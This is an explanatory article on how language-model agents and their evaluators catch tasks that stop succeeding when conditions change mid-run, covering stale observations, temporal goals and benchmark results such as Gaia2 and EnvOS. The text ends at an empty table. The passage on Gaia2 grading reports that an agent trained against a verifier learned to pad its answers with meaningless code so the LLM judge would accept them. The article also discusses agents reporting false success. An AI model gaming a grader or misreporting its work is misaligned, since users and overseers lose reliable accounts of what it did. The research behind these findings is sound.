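# How AI agents check whether a task still succeeds after conditions change mid-run

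## Background: a correct action can leave a task undone

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) use software on a user's behalf, for example to query databases, edit files, fill in forms and send messages. Conditions often change while the agent works. Colleagues edit the same records, services stop responding, and deadlines pass. An agent can therefore take every step correctly, given what it knew at the time, and still fail to do what the user asked. Most experiments on detecting such failures, whether by the agent or by a second program monitoring it, date from 2025 and 2026, though some of the methods come from older work on planning.

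### The agent loop

An agent works in steps. At each step, the model reads the user's instruction, the history so far and the result of its last action. It may reason first, and then it writes a tool call, a structured request to a piece of software ("create an event on Thursday at 14:00 in this room"). The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the response to the text that the model reads at the next step. *Aegis* (2025), a study of failures between agents and their environments, describes this cycle. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used a simple version with one tool call per step in *Gaia2*, a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) add memory to the cycle. The agent plans using what it has stored, acts, and updates its internal account of the world, so a mistake at any stage carries over into later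 cycles.

The model sees only what the calendar service returned at one moment, and that information gets older as the run goes on.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in the usual notation. The environment is in a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ drawn from $\mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state drawn from $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Other people's edits are part of the randomness of $\mathcal{P}$ and have no separate symbol. The agent therefore has to observe again, because it cannot reliably work out the new state from its old observation and its own action.

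### A room for ten people

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to book a room for ten people on Thursday at 14:00 and invite the team. The agent searches for free rooms, picks one that is large enough, books it, sends the invitations and reports back. The task can still fail in at least three ways, even if the agent makes no bad decisions.

In the case of the reassigned room, the data change because a building manager gives the room to someone else after the booking goes through. Google's help page on declined rooms explains that a room can decline an event at the time of booking or afterwards, and that a resource manager (someone with editing rights over the room) can remove it from an event even if neither the organizer nor the guests have changed the event. Guests can also lose the room by declining. In March 2023, Google turned on automatic room release by default for companies with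 structured meeting rooms (Google, 2023), which frees a room once all attendees but one decline. The exemptions cover rooms that hold 20 or more people and meetings longer than four hours, so they don't protect an ordinary meeting in a room for ten.

The timed-out invitation is an example of a failed service. The agent asks the mail system to invite the team but gets no answer within the time limit. The invitations may or may not have gone out before the connection broke. If the agent reports that everything is arranged, it risks a false success, which is a report that the task is done when it isn't. If it sends the invitations again, the team may get them twice.

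In the case of the lapsing hold, the booking system grants a provisional reservation that expires at 17:00 unless someone confirms it, so the reservation can be lost without anyone editing it or anything breaking. PULT's *Auto Check-In & No-Show Optimization for Meeting Rooms* describes a commercial version, in which the organizer gets a reminder in a chat application and an unconfirmed meeting loses its room at a deadline set relative to the meeting's start. Microsoft's *Enable room check-in and autorelease (optional)* describes a related rule, under which the system offers the room to others if nobody checks in within a set time after the start, ten minutes by default.

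### Accepted call, effect and goal

When a tool call returns without an error, the agent knows only that a service accepted the call. The action may not have had its intended effect, and even if it did, the user's goal may not be met.

HTTP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, distinguishes accepting a request from carrying it out. The documentation for Apache Juneau, a Java toolkit, reproduces the definition of status code 202, "Accepted", which means that the server has taken the request for processing but the request "might or might not be eventually acted upon". RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) quotes the 2014 HTTP standard, since replaced, which told servers to answer a deletion request with 202 if the deletion would likely succeed but had not happened yet, and with 200 or 204 once it had. An agent that reads every code in the 200s as "done" can therefore mistake an accepted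 request for a completed one.

A calendar system can accept a room booking and still leave a meeting without a room. Bhatt, in *Meeting event declined in outlook email but it sends invitee email*, a question on a Microsoft support forum, described booking a room and then booking it again for the same half hour through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Outlook calendars. The call returned "created". The room then declined by email because of the conflict, but the invitations went out anyway. A Microsoft representative replied that this is the default behaviour, since the system treats the room as one more attendee, and one attendee's refusal does not remove the organizer's meeting. The call had put an event on the calendar and invitations in people's inboxes, but the people invited had nowhere to meet. Hendrick (2023), in *Create calendar event location declined*, had the same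 problem with a room that had a restrictive booking policy, and found no warning in the response. These two forum posts show that the problem occurs in a widely used calendar system, but not how often.

The three cases of the room booking come out differently on the three facts:

| Case | Did the service accept the call? | Did the action have its effect? | Does the user's goal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
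| Reassigned room | Yes | Yes, until the manager undid it | No |
| Timed-out invitation | Unknown | Unknown | Only if the invitations went out |
| Lapsing hold, never confirmed | Yes | Yes, until 17:00 | Not after 17:00 |

Agents can miss even a plain sign that an action had no effect. In one failure that Wang and colleagues list, the operating system denies permission for a shell command, and the agent then issues commands that depend on the change the first one failed to make. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in agents, tests how an agent responds when its last action has left the environment unchanged. A judge reads what the agent thinks and does next, and gives it two points if it recognises the failure and adjusts, one if it retries or waits without mentioning the failure, and zero if it carries on as though the action had worked.

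### What the system holds and what the agent saw

The authoritative state is what the database, service or file system currently holds, and an observation is what the agent last saw of it. For the reassigned room, the authoritative state is a calendar entry in another team's name, while the agent's context still contains a booking confirmation from earlier in the run. The confirmation was true when it arrived but is now stale, and rereading it will not reveal the change, because text in the agent's context does not update.

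*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building test environments that change mid-task, divides the path from record to agent into four stages: the record itself, the page the application served, the frame that reached the model, and the model's understanding of that frame. An evaluator can log what was served and what was delivered, but can't tell from either log whether the model understood it. The division matters when something goes wrong, because an agent that never received the new value has not made the same mistake as one that received it and ignored it.

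Sometimes a fact is also recorded in several places, and someone has to decide which record to trust. Williams (2025), in *Graph API returns responseStatus*, reported an intermittent fault in which the room's calendar held the booking but the organizer's copy of the event never showed that the room had accepted. An agent that trusted the organizer's copy would conclude that it had no room and might book another. The room's calendar is the better record of whether the team has a room, because later booking requests are checked against it for conflicts.

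An agent can learn of a change by being told or by checking. A change is silent if nobody announces it to the agent, though the agent could find it by checking. Whether a change is silent can depend on a configuration detail. According to Google, when a room declines an invitation, the organizer gets an email, while guests get none but can see the room's status in the event. If the event is on a secondary calendar, nobody gets an email. Even when the organizer gets one, the change is still silent for an agent that doesn't receive updates from the organizer's inbox.

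Meta's *ARE* (2025), the simulation platform on which Gaia2 runs, has a verbosity setting that controls which events the agent is notified about. At low verbosity, the agent is notified only of user messages. Medium verbosity adds emails, other messages and calendar events, and high verbosity covers everything. At every level, the agent can still check the inbox itself. An evaluator can therefore announce an event to one agent and leave the same event unannounced for another.

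### Before the last action, or after it

What can fairly be expected of an agent depends on when the change happens. Suppose the manager reassigns the room after the agent has booked it but before it has sent the invitations. The invitations depend on the room, so checking the room's calendar before sending them would keep the agent from directing the team to the wrong place. Tests of stale information usually introduce the change at this stage, while the agent still has an action to take that depends on it. Kadu and colleagues change the record only after the application has served the old value and before the agent commits its decision, and they leave the source readable throughout. They then judge the result against the authoritative state at the moment of that commit. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a reference solution to identify the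 first action whose correctness depends on the change, and schedules the change before that action. An agent that has verifiably finished the work before the change arrives gets credit for it.

Suppose the manager reassigns the room on Wednesday, two days after the agent reported success. The agent made no error, its report was true, and any check it could have made on Monday would have passed, but the team has no room on Thursday. Only a later check can catch this, and someone has to arrange it in advance. This raises the question of how long an agent should remain responsible for a task.

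The lapsing hold is an intermediate case. If the agent stops work at 16:00, it loses the room after its last action, as in the Wednesday case. But if the booking system's response gave the 17:00 deadline, the agent overlooked a foreseeable loss when it ended its run without confirming the hold.

### Why a fixed world hides the problem

A conventional benchmark gives the agent a starting state and a task, then grades what it leaves behind. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses a typical arrangement, in which the agent's accepted calls run against one canonical database and an evaluator then compares the final database with a "gold" state obtained by replay. Nothing else happens between the agent's steps. *ARE*, by Froger and colleagues, describes most agent benchmarks as static or synchronous, meaning that the environment changes only when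 the agent acts. It gives as examples τ-bench and SWE-bench, which tests repairs to software repositories, since both pause the environment while the agent works. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) describes SWE-bench the same way, along with WebArena, which tests web navigation, and OSWorld, which tests the use of an operating system.

For example, two agents might each book the room, send the invitations and report, with the second also rereading the room's calendar just before it reports. If nothing changes during the run, both leave the database in the same state and get the same score, but the second agent uses more time and money. A developer who picks agents by score and cost would therefore pick the first. If a manager reassigns the room halfway through, however, only the second agent can find out.

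The grading has to change as well. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with sudden mid-task disruptions, gives the example of an agent told to buy the cheapest flight while prices shift. The ticket that was cheapest when the agent searched may no longer be cheapest when it buys, and an answer key written for the original prices would then mark the wrong purchase as correct.

Deadlines also have no effect if the simulated world pauses while the model thinks, because a 17:00 deadline never arrives however long the model deliberates. Froger and colleagues therefore let the model's thinking time advance the simulated clock, so that other events can occur while it reasons.

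Some of these tests are not entirely fixed. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a method for keeping a structured record of state, points to "dual-control" benchmarks in which the simulated customer can also change the shared database, though the agent is already talking to that customer. A test in a fixed world can reveal that an agent ignores an error message, as in the refused shell command. It cannot reveal that an agent relies on a true observation for too long, because only the agent's own actions can make an observation out of date in such a world.

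Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, use the term "clean interface" for the underlying assumption that rules are stable, tools are reliable and success has a single explicit measure. They argue that this assumption often leads evaluators to overestimate how ready agents are for deployment. Their evidence comes from a grid game with spreading hazards and noisy sensors, which is fairly different from managing a calendar. In SWE-Shift, which is closer to ordinary work, all 17 of the coding systems that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded less often when something changed partway through.

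Solving the room booking problem takes six pieces of work. Someone has to state the condition that must hold in terms of the calendar's records, not the agent's actions: a room for ten, reserved for this meeting on Thursday at 14:00, with the whole team invited. The agent has to notice when something it saw earlier may no longer be true, and check the record while the answer is still useful. If the room is no longer available, the agent has to repair the plan without disturbing the parts that still work, and report the current state to the user, including anything it could not confirm. An evaluator has to test all of this by deliberately changing conditions while the agent runs. When an agent fails such a test, the cause may be a change that never happened, an update that never reached the agent, or a grader that scored the run wrongly. Kadu and colleagues built their framework to address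 this difficulty.

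## Stating what must be true, and at what time

The statement "this meeting has a room for ten on Thursday at 14:00" can be true on Monday and false on Wednesday, so whoever judges the task also needs to know the time at which it must be true. Let $S(t)$ be the authoritative state at clock time $t$, and let the goal condition $G$ be a test that returns true or false for any such state. $G$ tests only what the calendar, folder or database holds, not whether each of the agent's calls met its own postcondition.

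### Four readings of "done"

The timing is easier to follow in a smaller example than the room. At 0 s, a user asks an agent to put a sales file in a shared folder within 30 seconds. The file arrives at 22 s, the agent reports success at 25 s, the deadline passes at 30 s, the file vanishes at 40 s, and the user opens the folder at 60 s. $G$ is "the file is in the folder". With $r$ for the time of the report, $d$ for the deadline and $h$ for the length of some period after the report, "done" can mean four things:

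| Reading | Formula | On this timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Done at report | $G(S(r))$ | True: the file is there at 25 s |
| Done by the deadline | $\exists t \in [0, d]: G(S(t))$ | True from 22 s |
| Done at the deadline | $G(S(d))$ | True: the file is there at 30 s |
| Done and lasting | $\forall t \in [r, r+h]: G(S(t))$ | True for $h = 10$ s, false for $h = 35$ s |

The agent can truthfully claim success on any of the first three rows even though the user finds an empty folder. "Done and lasting" has no definite meaning until someone sets $h$, which is 35 seconds here because the period that mattered to the user ran until 60 s.

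Small changes to the timeline would make the other readings give different results. If the file had arrived at 22 s and vanished at 24 s, the task would count as done only on the "by the deadline" reading. If the agent had reported at 20 s, its report would have been a false success, even though the file was in place at the deadline. If the file had vanished at 28 s, the report would have been true when the agent made it, but the file would have been gone at the deadline.

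The right choice depends on what the user needs the result for. Someone submitting a form needs it done before the portal closes, and it doesn't matter if the portal later archives the form. The room booking needs a version of "done and lasting" that covers the period from Thursday at 14:00 until the meeting ends. The choice makes no difference in conventional benchmarks when an agent finishes on time, because all four readings give the same answer in a fixed world.

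### Goals to reach and goals to keep

An achievement goal requires the agent to make $G$ true once ("done by the deadline"), while a maintenance goal requires $G$ to stay true ("done and lasting"). Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, has an operator for each. $\Diamond G$ ("eventually $G$") is true if $G$ holds at some moment from now on, and $\Box G$ ("always $G$") is true if $G$ holds at every such moment. Timed versions limit these moments to an interval, so the two goals for the sales file are $\Diamond_{[0,30]}\,G$ and $\Box_{[25,60]}\,G$.

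The identity $\Box G = \neg\Diamond\neg G$ connects the operators by defining "the file is always in place" as "there is never a moment without the file". The two kinds of goal therefore need different evidence. Seeing the file once before 30 s confirms the achievement goal permanently. Seeing the folder empty once shows that the maintenance goal has failed, but no single sighting of the file can show that it has succeeded.

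AI researchers have long asked when an agent may stop pursuing a goal. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines a "persistent goal" as one that an agent keeps until the agent has achieved it, knows it to be impossible, or finds that it is no longer relevant. The paper formalises work by the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an intention leads an agent to track whether its actions succeed and to try again if they don't. Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

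A persistent goal is an achievement goal with rules for when the agent may drop it. An agent that sees the file at 25 s may drop the goal, and the definition gives it no reason to look again at 40 s. A maintenance goal needs a different rule, which lets the agent drop the goal when the period ends. The agent also has to apply these rules to its beliefs, because it has no other access to the world. If stale information leads it to believe that the file is in place, it will drop the goal and report a false success without breaking any rule.

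### Why a verdict needs a third value

Suppose a verifier watches the folder while the agent works, and at 27 s someone asks it whether the task will be done at the deadline. The file is there, but the deadline hasn't come, so answering either "true" or "false" would be a guess.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, addressed this problem for monitors that check a running program. LTL is linear temporal logic, the logic of $\Diamond$ and $\Box$, and TLTL is its timed form. Their semantics has three truth values. The verdict on a property is true if the property will hold however the run continues, false if it will fail however the run continues, and inconclusive otherwise. The same researchers gave the reason for this semantics in *Monitoring of real-time properties*: the standard models of temporal logic are infinite runs, and a monitor only ever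 has a finite one.

For the sales file, the verdicts change as the run goes on:

| Time of verdict | Done at report | Done by the deadline | Done at the deadline | Done and lasting to 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 25 s | True | True | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 30 s | True | True | True | Undetermined |
| 40 s | True | True | True | False |

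If the file had stayed, the last column would have remained undetermined until 60 s and then become true. Without an end time it could never become true, because the file might always vanish later. No finite run can settle a rule such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because an overdue answer could still arrive and another request could always follow. Goals like these therefore need a deadline or end time to be checkable. Some monitors also split "undetermined" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", which is useful for progress reports. At 27 s, such a monitor would classify the task as possibly true at the deadline.

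Missing evidence, as with the timed-out invitations, leads to the same verdict for a different reason. Waiting will settle a question about the future. A question about the invitations needs a query to the mail system, and waiting alone may never answer it. A verifier with only two values has to file both cases under success or failure, and if it picks success it produces exactly the false reports that it was meant to catch. (A live service also has to decide how long a verdict may stay open before it counts as a failure.)

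### Impossible, redundant and pointless goals

Suppose every room for ten is taken all Thursday. $G$ is false now, but the verdict on "done by the deadline" is still undetermined, because another team may release a room. An agent can seldom prove that $G$ will never become true, but it can usually establish that none of its own permitted actions will make it true. It should report that finding and the time it checked.

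Gaia2 tests something close to this in its Ambiguity category. Froger and colleagues had annotators write tasks that lack a necessary fact, such as a cab ride without a pickup point, or that ask for something the environment can't supply, such as an item that is out of stock. The agent should complete the unambiguous steps and then tell the user about the problem. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting did this in 51.9% of runs, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.2%. Models tended to carry out the first approach that looked valid. The category also contains requests with several valid answers, so these scores do not separately measure how well agents handle impossible tasks. In the published examples, the obstacle exists from the start, so an agent that handles them may still fail to notice when a feasible task becomes impossible during a run.

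A colleague may also book a suitable room for the meeting before the agent does. $G$ then holds, because it concerns the calendar and not the agent's work, so the agent should stop. An agent that measures progress by its own completed calls will book a second room. For some tasks, it matters who acted. If the user owes someone an apology, one from a colleague isn't a substitute, so $G$ has to include the sender.

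The hardest case is a goal that no longer serves a purpose. If the team cancels the meeting, the agent can still book the room, but nobody benefits. Cohen and Levesque's relevance condition covers this, but an agent can apply it only if it knows the reason for the request, and "book a room for ten on Thursday" doesn't include one. If the meeting disappears from the calendar, the team may have cancelled it, or somebody may be rescheduling it by deleting and recreating the event. An agent that guesses wrong will either book a room nobody needs or leave the meeting without one, so it is usually better to ask the user if there is time.

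### Changes after hand-over

Whether losing the file at 40 s counts as a failure depends on $h$. A temporal-logic formula has no way to specify who should have prevented the loss.

Whether the agent could have foreseen the loss depends on the cause. If it saved the file in a temporary folder that the system empties every minute, it could have foreseen the loss, as it could the lapse of the unconfirmed room hold at 17:00. If a colleague deleted the file, only a later check could have caught it, as with the room reassigned on Wednesday. Such checks cost money and may need permissions that end with the task, so it seems unreasonable to treat them as part of every request. A fair default is that the agent is responsible for what it knew or could have looked up when it reported, including any expiry date, and that it states when it last checked. Anything beyond that needs an explicit arrangement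 about who watches, until when, and what they may do if $G$ stops holding. Without such an arrangement, the user in the example can fairly be annoyed that the file is gone, but can't fairly call the report false.

### Conditions that depend on the clock

In some requests, the timing is part of the goal. One of Gaia2's tasks is to message the colleagues the user is meeting today, ask who should order the cab, and order one if nobody has responded after three minutes. If the messages go out at time $m$, the agent should order the cab at about $m + 180$ s, and only if no reply has arrived by then. Ordering after one minute or after ten is a failure. The agent also has to act on the absence of a reply, which it can't confirm until the three minutes are up.

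Gaia2's Time category has 160 scenarios, all solvable within five minutes of simulated time. Some depend on the clock alone, such as deleting new emails every minute for four minutes. Others depend on an event, such as buying red running shoes as soon as a pair in size 6 is available for less than $100. The agent has tools to read the clock, wait for a set period, or wait for the next notification, and the simulation skips ahead while it waits. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and testing agents, traces a scenario step by step. The agent emails a film-night invitation to four people and tells the user which day it chose. The replies come 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds after the message to the user. Once the agent has finished its turn, the platform moves the clock forward 102 seconds to the first reply, without any real time passing.

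In the 160 Adaptability scenarios, the agent acts on a user's task and makes its first report, then must adapt to an event that results from something it did, such as a reply to its email. The scenarios also include misleading events. *SCLATE* traces one case in which the agent puts four products in a shopping cart, creates a party event, asks a friend, Kaida, to confirm, and reports. One second later, Kaida answers that she wants only items under $13 and a party on Saturday, and a third person sends an email that repeats the request as a distraction. A successful agent removes three items, moves the party, checks out and reports the total. Only 3 of 15 combinations of model and surrounding software passed.

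The agent's first report in such a scenario can be entirely true, so treating the task as done at that point would end it too early. Froger and colleagues write the agent's duties into the request to avoid a dispute about them. The user says in advance what the agent may do if somebody replies with a different plan, without hinting at the exact steps, so the agent never has to work out whether the user's purpose has changed. This makes grading fair, but it leaves out the problem of pointless goals, which an agent would meet in an office.

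### How Gaia2 grades a run

Gaia2's verifier grades a run by comparing the agent's write actions (those that change something) with a minimal correct sequence that annotators prepared, rather than by testing $G$ on the final state. The agent may take any number of read actions.

The verifier first checks that the agent used each write tool exactly as many times as in the reference. It then takes the reference actions in order of dependency and looks for a matching agent action for each, failing the run if any has no match. Fields such as an email's identifier must be identical, while an LLM judges whether free text is equivalent. An action must come after those it depends on, but independent actions may come in any order. If the reference gives a delay of more than one second after an earlier action or event, the agent's action must fall between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due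 time. Annotators give actions that are due "immediately" a delay of two seconds so that the timing check applies to them.

The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. An LLM given the same criteria and all of the agent's actions in one prompt agreed on 72%, and barely half of the runs it accepted had succeeded. But when Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of the verifier, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless code that the verifier's LLM component accepted, and they had to add a check on style.

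Grading actions also has drawbacks, because it can fail an agent that would pass a test of $G$. If an agent puts an event on the wrong day and then corrects it, the calendar is right but the agent's write actions no longer match the reference. An agent that sends the right message through the Messages application fails if the reference used Chats. The evaluation also ends after the final report, so Gaia2 can measure whether an agent acted in time and adapted to a reply, but not whether its final result lasted.

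### Results by category

Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times with the same simple agent loop. These are the average percentages of runs that passed:

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
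| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 20.1 |

The overall score also includes two other categories, one in which the evaluators add noise and one in which the agent must work through other agents. GPT-5 at its high setting had the highest overall score, 42.1%, but passed no Time scenarios. More reasoning raised its Execution scores but lowered its Time scores, because the simulated clock runs while the model thinks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time, GPT-5's Time score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 was therefore too slow in about a third of the Time scenarios and failed the rest even when its thinking time didn't count.

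Letting the models make several tool calls at once did not help much. It cut more than 200 seconds from GPT-5's average run on the Time scenarios at its low setting, but the score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. In their conference slides, Froger and colleagues note that stronger models read much more before their first write action. This works well when a goal has no deadline, but it can make the model act too late when there is one.

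Later scores on Time are higher, but they come from a different sample. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) used 128 scenarios in four categories. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 21.9% of the Time scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash 25.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1%, each working alone in a simple loop. In the paper's own system, a coordinating model hands subtasks to other agents, which can pause to ask for a new goal or new tools. This system reached 37.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. Each scenario is worth about three points, so the system passed four more scenarios than Gemini 3 Flash did alone.

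On Adaptability, AutoAgents, a system that fixes its agents and their roles before work begins, scored zero with all three models, while the same models working alone scored between 21.9% and 37.5%. A goal divided up in advance is hard to revise when the reply arrives. Feng and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 37.5% to 46.9% by letting agents ask for changes during the work.

Low scores can also come from faults in the test. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks, including Gaia2, to a common format and had people review some of the hardest tasks. In all four Gaia2 tasks that reached this review, the converted version never triggered the events that the verifier required, so the runs timed out whatever the agent did. These four tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so they can't show how widespread the fault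 was, but they do make a timeout in that version poor evidence of a slow agent.

### Whether agents notice that time has passed

A fast agent may still fail to consider how old its information is. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with conversations in which an agent has already called a tool and the user then sends a follow-up message. In some, the user asks whether an earlier booking still holds. In others, the user repeats a request that has already succeeded, as though they had forgotten. The agent can answer from the information it already has or call the tool again.

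The conversations cover 76 situations, from published regulations that hardly change to stock prices that change within seconds. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges were confident. They scored each model by

$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right),$$

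where the first fraction is the share of cases needing a tool call in which the model made one, and the second is the share of cases not needing a call in which it made none. Guessing gives 50%.

The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. With timestamps, most models called tools more often both when a new call was needed and when it wasn't, so they did not get much better at telling the two apart. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough measure of how old their information was. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

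The test scores models against what people would do, and its conversations aren't connected to live records. A model that rechecks a flight booking after ten minutes may lose marks even if the call would have caught a cancellation. The low scores are therefore better evidence that models use elapsed time poorly than of how often they would give wrong answers. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, similarly notes that agents in earlier work kept failing even when they had timestamps, so access to the time is not enough.

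Cheng and colleagues found that a one-line reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. A longer instruction with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but most other models very little. Training on the human judgements produced large gains on situations the models had not seen in training, though only for open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

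## Noticing that earlier information is out of date

An agent can know that its information is an hour old without knowing whether it is still correct. To find out, it has to get the current value and then use it, and it can fail at either step.

### From the change to the decision

One of the insurance tasks built by Kadu and colleagues shows the steps. An agent has to approve a payment, which is the smaller of the eligible amount (the amount claimed minus the deductible) and the limit on the policy record. The eligible amount is 3,931.22, and the limit is 1,400 when the agent reads it. As the agent opens the approval form, the limit rises to 3,575. The agent will approve the right amount, 3,575, only if the record changes, a page shows the new limit, the model receives that page, and the model uses the new limit in its calculation. Each link needs its own evidence:

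| Link | Evidence that establishes it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The record changed | The database row before and after, and a log entry with the time | Whether any page showed the new value |
| A page or message showed the new value | A saved copy of what the application served after the change | Whether the model received it |
| The model received it | The text or image in the request sent to the model | Whether the model took it in |
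| The model used it | An action that would have been different with the old value | Why the model acted as it did |

A log entry doesn't prove that the record changed, because a program can log a change that never reaches the database. Kadu and colleagues discard any run in which that happens. It can also be unclear what the model received. In their insurance runs with Claude models, the surrounding program put the text of each page in the prompt and told the model to open a screenshot of the page from a file. The logs record the model opening the screenshot on 574 of 654 steps. On the other 80, it may have had only the text.

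An evaluator has to infer from the agent's action whether the agent used a particular value. For example, an agent that approves 1,400 has used the old limit. In all ten claims, Kadu and colleagues chose amounts for which the old and new limits lead to different payments. In three of them, the new limit is also higher than the eligible amount, so an agent that copies the new limit without doing the calculation gets the wrong answer. A script that always copied the displayed limit failed those three even when that limit was current.

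If the agent never received the new limit, it needs a reason to check again, or the application needs to show it the limit. If the agent received the new limit and still approved 1,400, it needs a better way to keep track of what it knows.

### Updating beliefs and revising them

When an agent receives new information, it has to work out what else to believe. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, argued that this depends on whether the world has changed. An agent revises its beliefs when it learns more about a world that has stayed the same, for example that something it believed was wrong all along, and updates them when the world has changed.

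Suppose a receptionist tells the agent that exactly one of two large rooms, A and B, is free on Thursday, and the agent then learns that A is free. The agent can conclude that B isn't free if A was free all along, but not if a team has just released A. In that case, B may have been the free room when the receptionist spoke, and both may be free now.

The difference can be put formally. Let $K$ be the set of situations the agent considers possible, $N$ the set of situations in which the new information is true, and $d(v,w)$ the number of facts on which situations $v$ and $w$ differ. A simple version of each operation is

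$$\text{revise}(K,N)=\{w\in N : \min_{v\in K} d(v,w)\ \text{is as small as possible}\},$$

$$\text{update}(K,N)=\bigcup_{v\in K}\{w\in N : d(v,w)\ \text{is as small as possible}\}.$$

Revision keeps the situations in $N$ that are closest to $K$ as a whole. "A free, B not" is already in $K$, at distance zero, so revision keeps only that one. Update takes each situation in $K$ separately and changes it as little as possible to reach a situation in $N$. "A free, B not" stays as it is, while "B free, A not" becomes "both free", so the agent has to keep both possibilities.

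The distinction between outdated and mistaken information also affects how far an agent should trust a source during a task. If the room's calendar showed one booking on Monday and a different one on Wednesday because a manager reassigned the room, the calendar was right both times. If Monday's entry was a mistake, the agent has a reason to doubt other entries by the same person. The agent should also tell the user whether their team lost the room to another team or never had it.

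An agent can't tell which case applies from a new value on a page alone, but it often can from an edit time or change history. Without either, it is safer to reread the related facts than to deduce them from old ones. The deduction that B isn't free is valid only if nothing has changed since the receptionist spoke.

### The clinic and insurance experiments

EnvOS tests whether agents update outdated information. An agent reads a correct value from a record, which then changes without any announcement. The experiments measure how much it helps to show the agent extra information just before it commits to an action.

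In the clinic task, an agent combines information from emails, a calendar and a booking portal to choose and confirm a suitable appointment. The portal shows where a session will take place. At the agent's first request to the booking form after that, the location changes. Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 of these tasks under three conditions, with at most 48 actions each time:

- The confirmation step showed nothing extra.
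- It showed a reminder to verify the session, with a link to the original record but not the new location.
- It showed the same reminder and link together with the current location.

The insurance task has two conditions. The approval step shows either no policy information or the current policy record, which includes the limit but not the payment to approve. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted the same ten claims under both conditions, with at most 40 actions. The record changed in every run in the table below, and the agent could return to it at any time.

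| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 |
| Insurance, Opus 5 | 10/10 | Not tested | 10/10 |
| Insurance, Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | Not tested | 9/10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | Not tested | 5/10 |

The reminder hardly helped in the clinic task. Opus 5 followed the link in only one of 16 runs, so at least one of its two successes didn't come from following the link. It failed only once when the location was displayed, in a run where it never made a booking. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that telling models to be aware of elapsed time changed almost nothing.

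In the insurance runs with nothing extra on display, an agent could learn the new limit only by reopening the policy page. Opus 5 did so in all ten of its runs, Sonnet 5 did so once, and Gemini never did. The agent approved the right amount in all 11 runs in which it reopened the page and failed in the other 19. These models could use the new limit once they had it, but Sonnet 5 and Gemini lacked a reason to look for it.

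Showing the current record seems to have given Sonnet 5 a reason to recheck the policy page, which it reopened in eight of ten runs. It approved the claim 65 to 200 seconds after the change, compared with 22 to 72 seconds when nothing extra was shown. In its one remaining failure, the amount was right but the final report broke a formatting rule.

Gemini's 5/10 also needs careful interpretation because it reflects both how efficiently Gemini worked and whether it noticed the change. With the current record on display, Gemini never approved the old amount. It approved the right amount in five runs and used up its 40 actions in the other five without approving anything.

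#### Which gains survive correction

Kadu and colleagues compared conditions task by task. If the extra information made no difference, then a task that came out differently under two conditions would be equally likely to favour either one. When all $n$ such tasks favour the same condition, the probability of a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

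| Comparison | Tasks favouring more information | Tasks favouring less | Same result | $p$ | $p$ corrected for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
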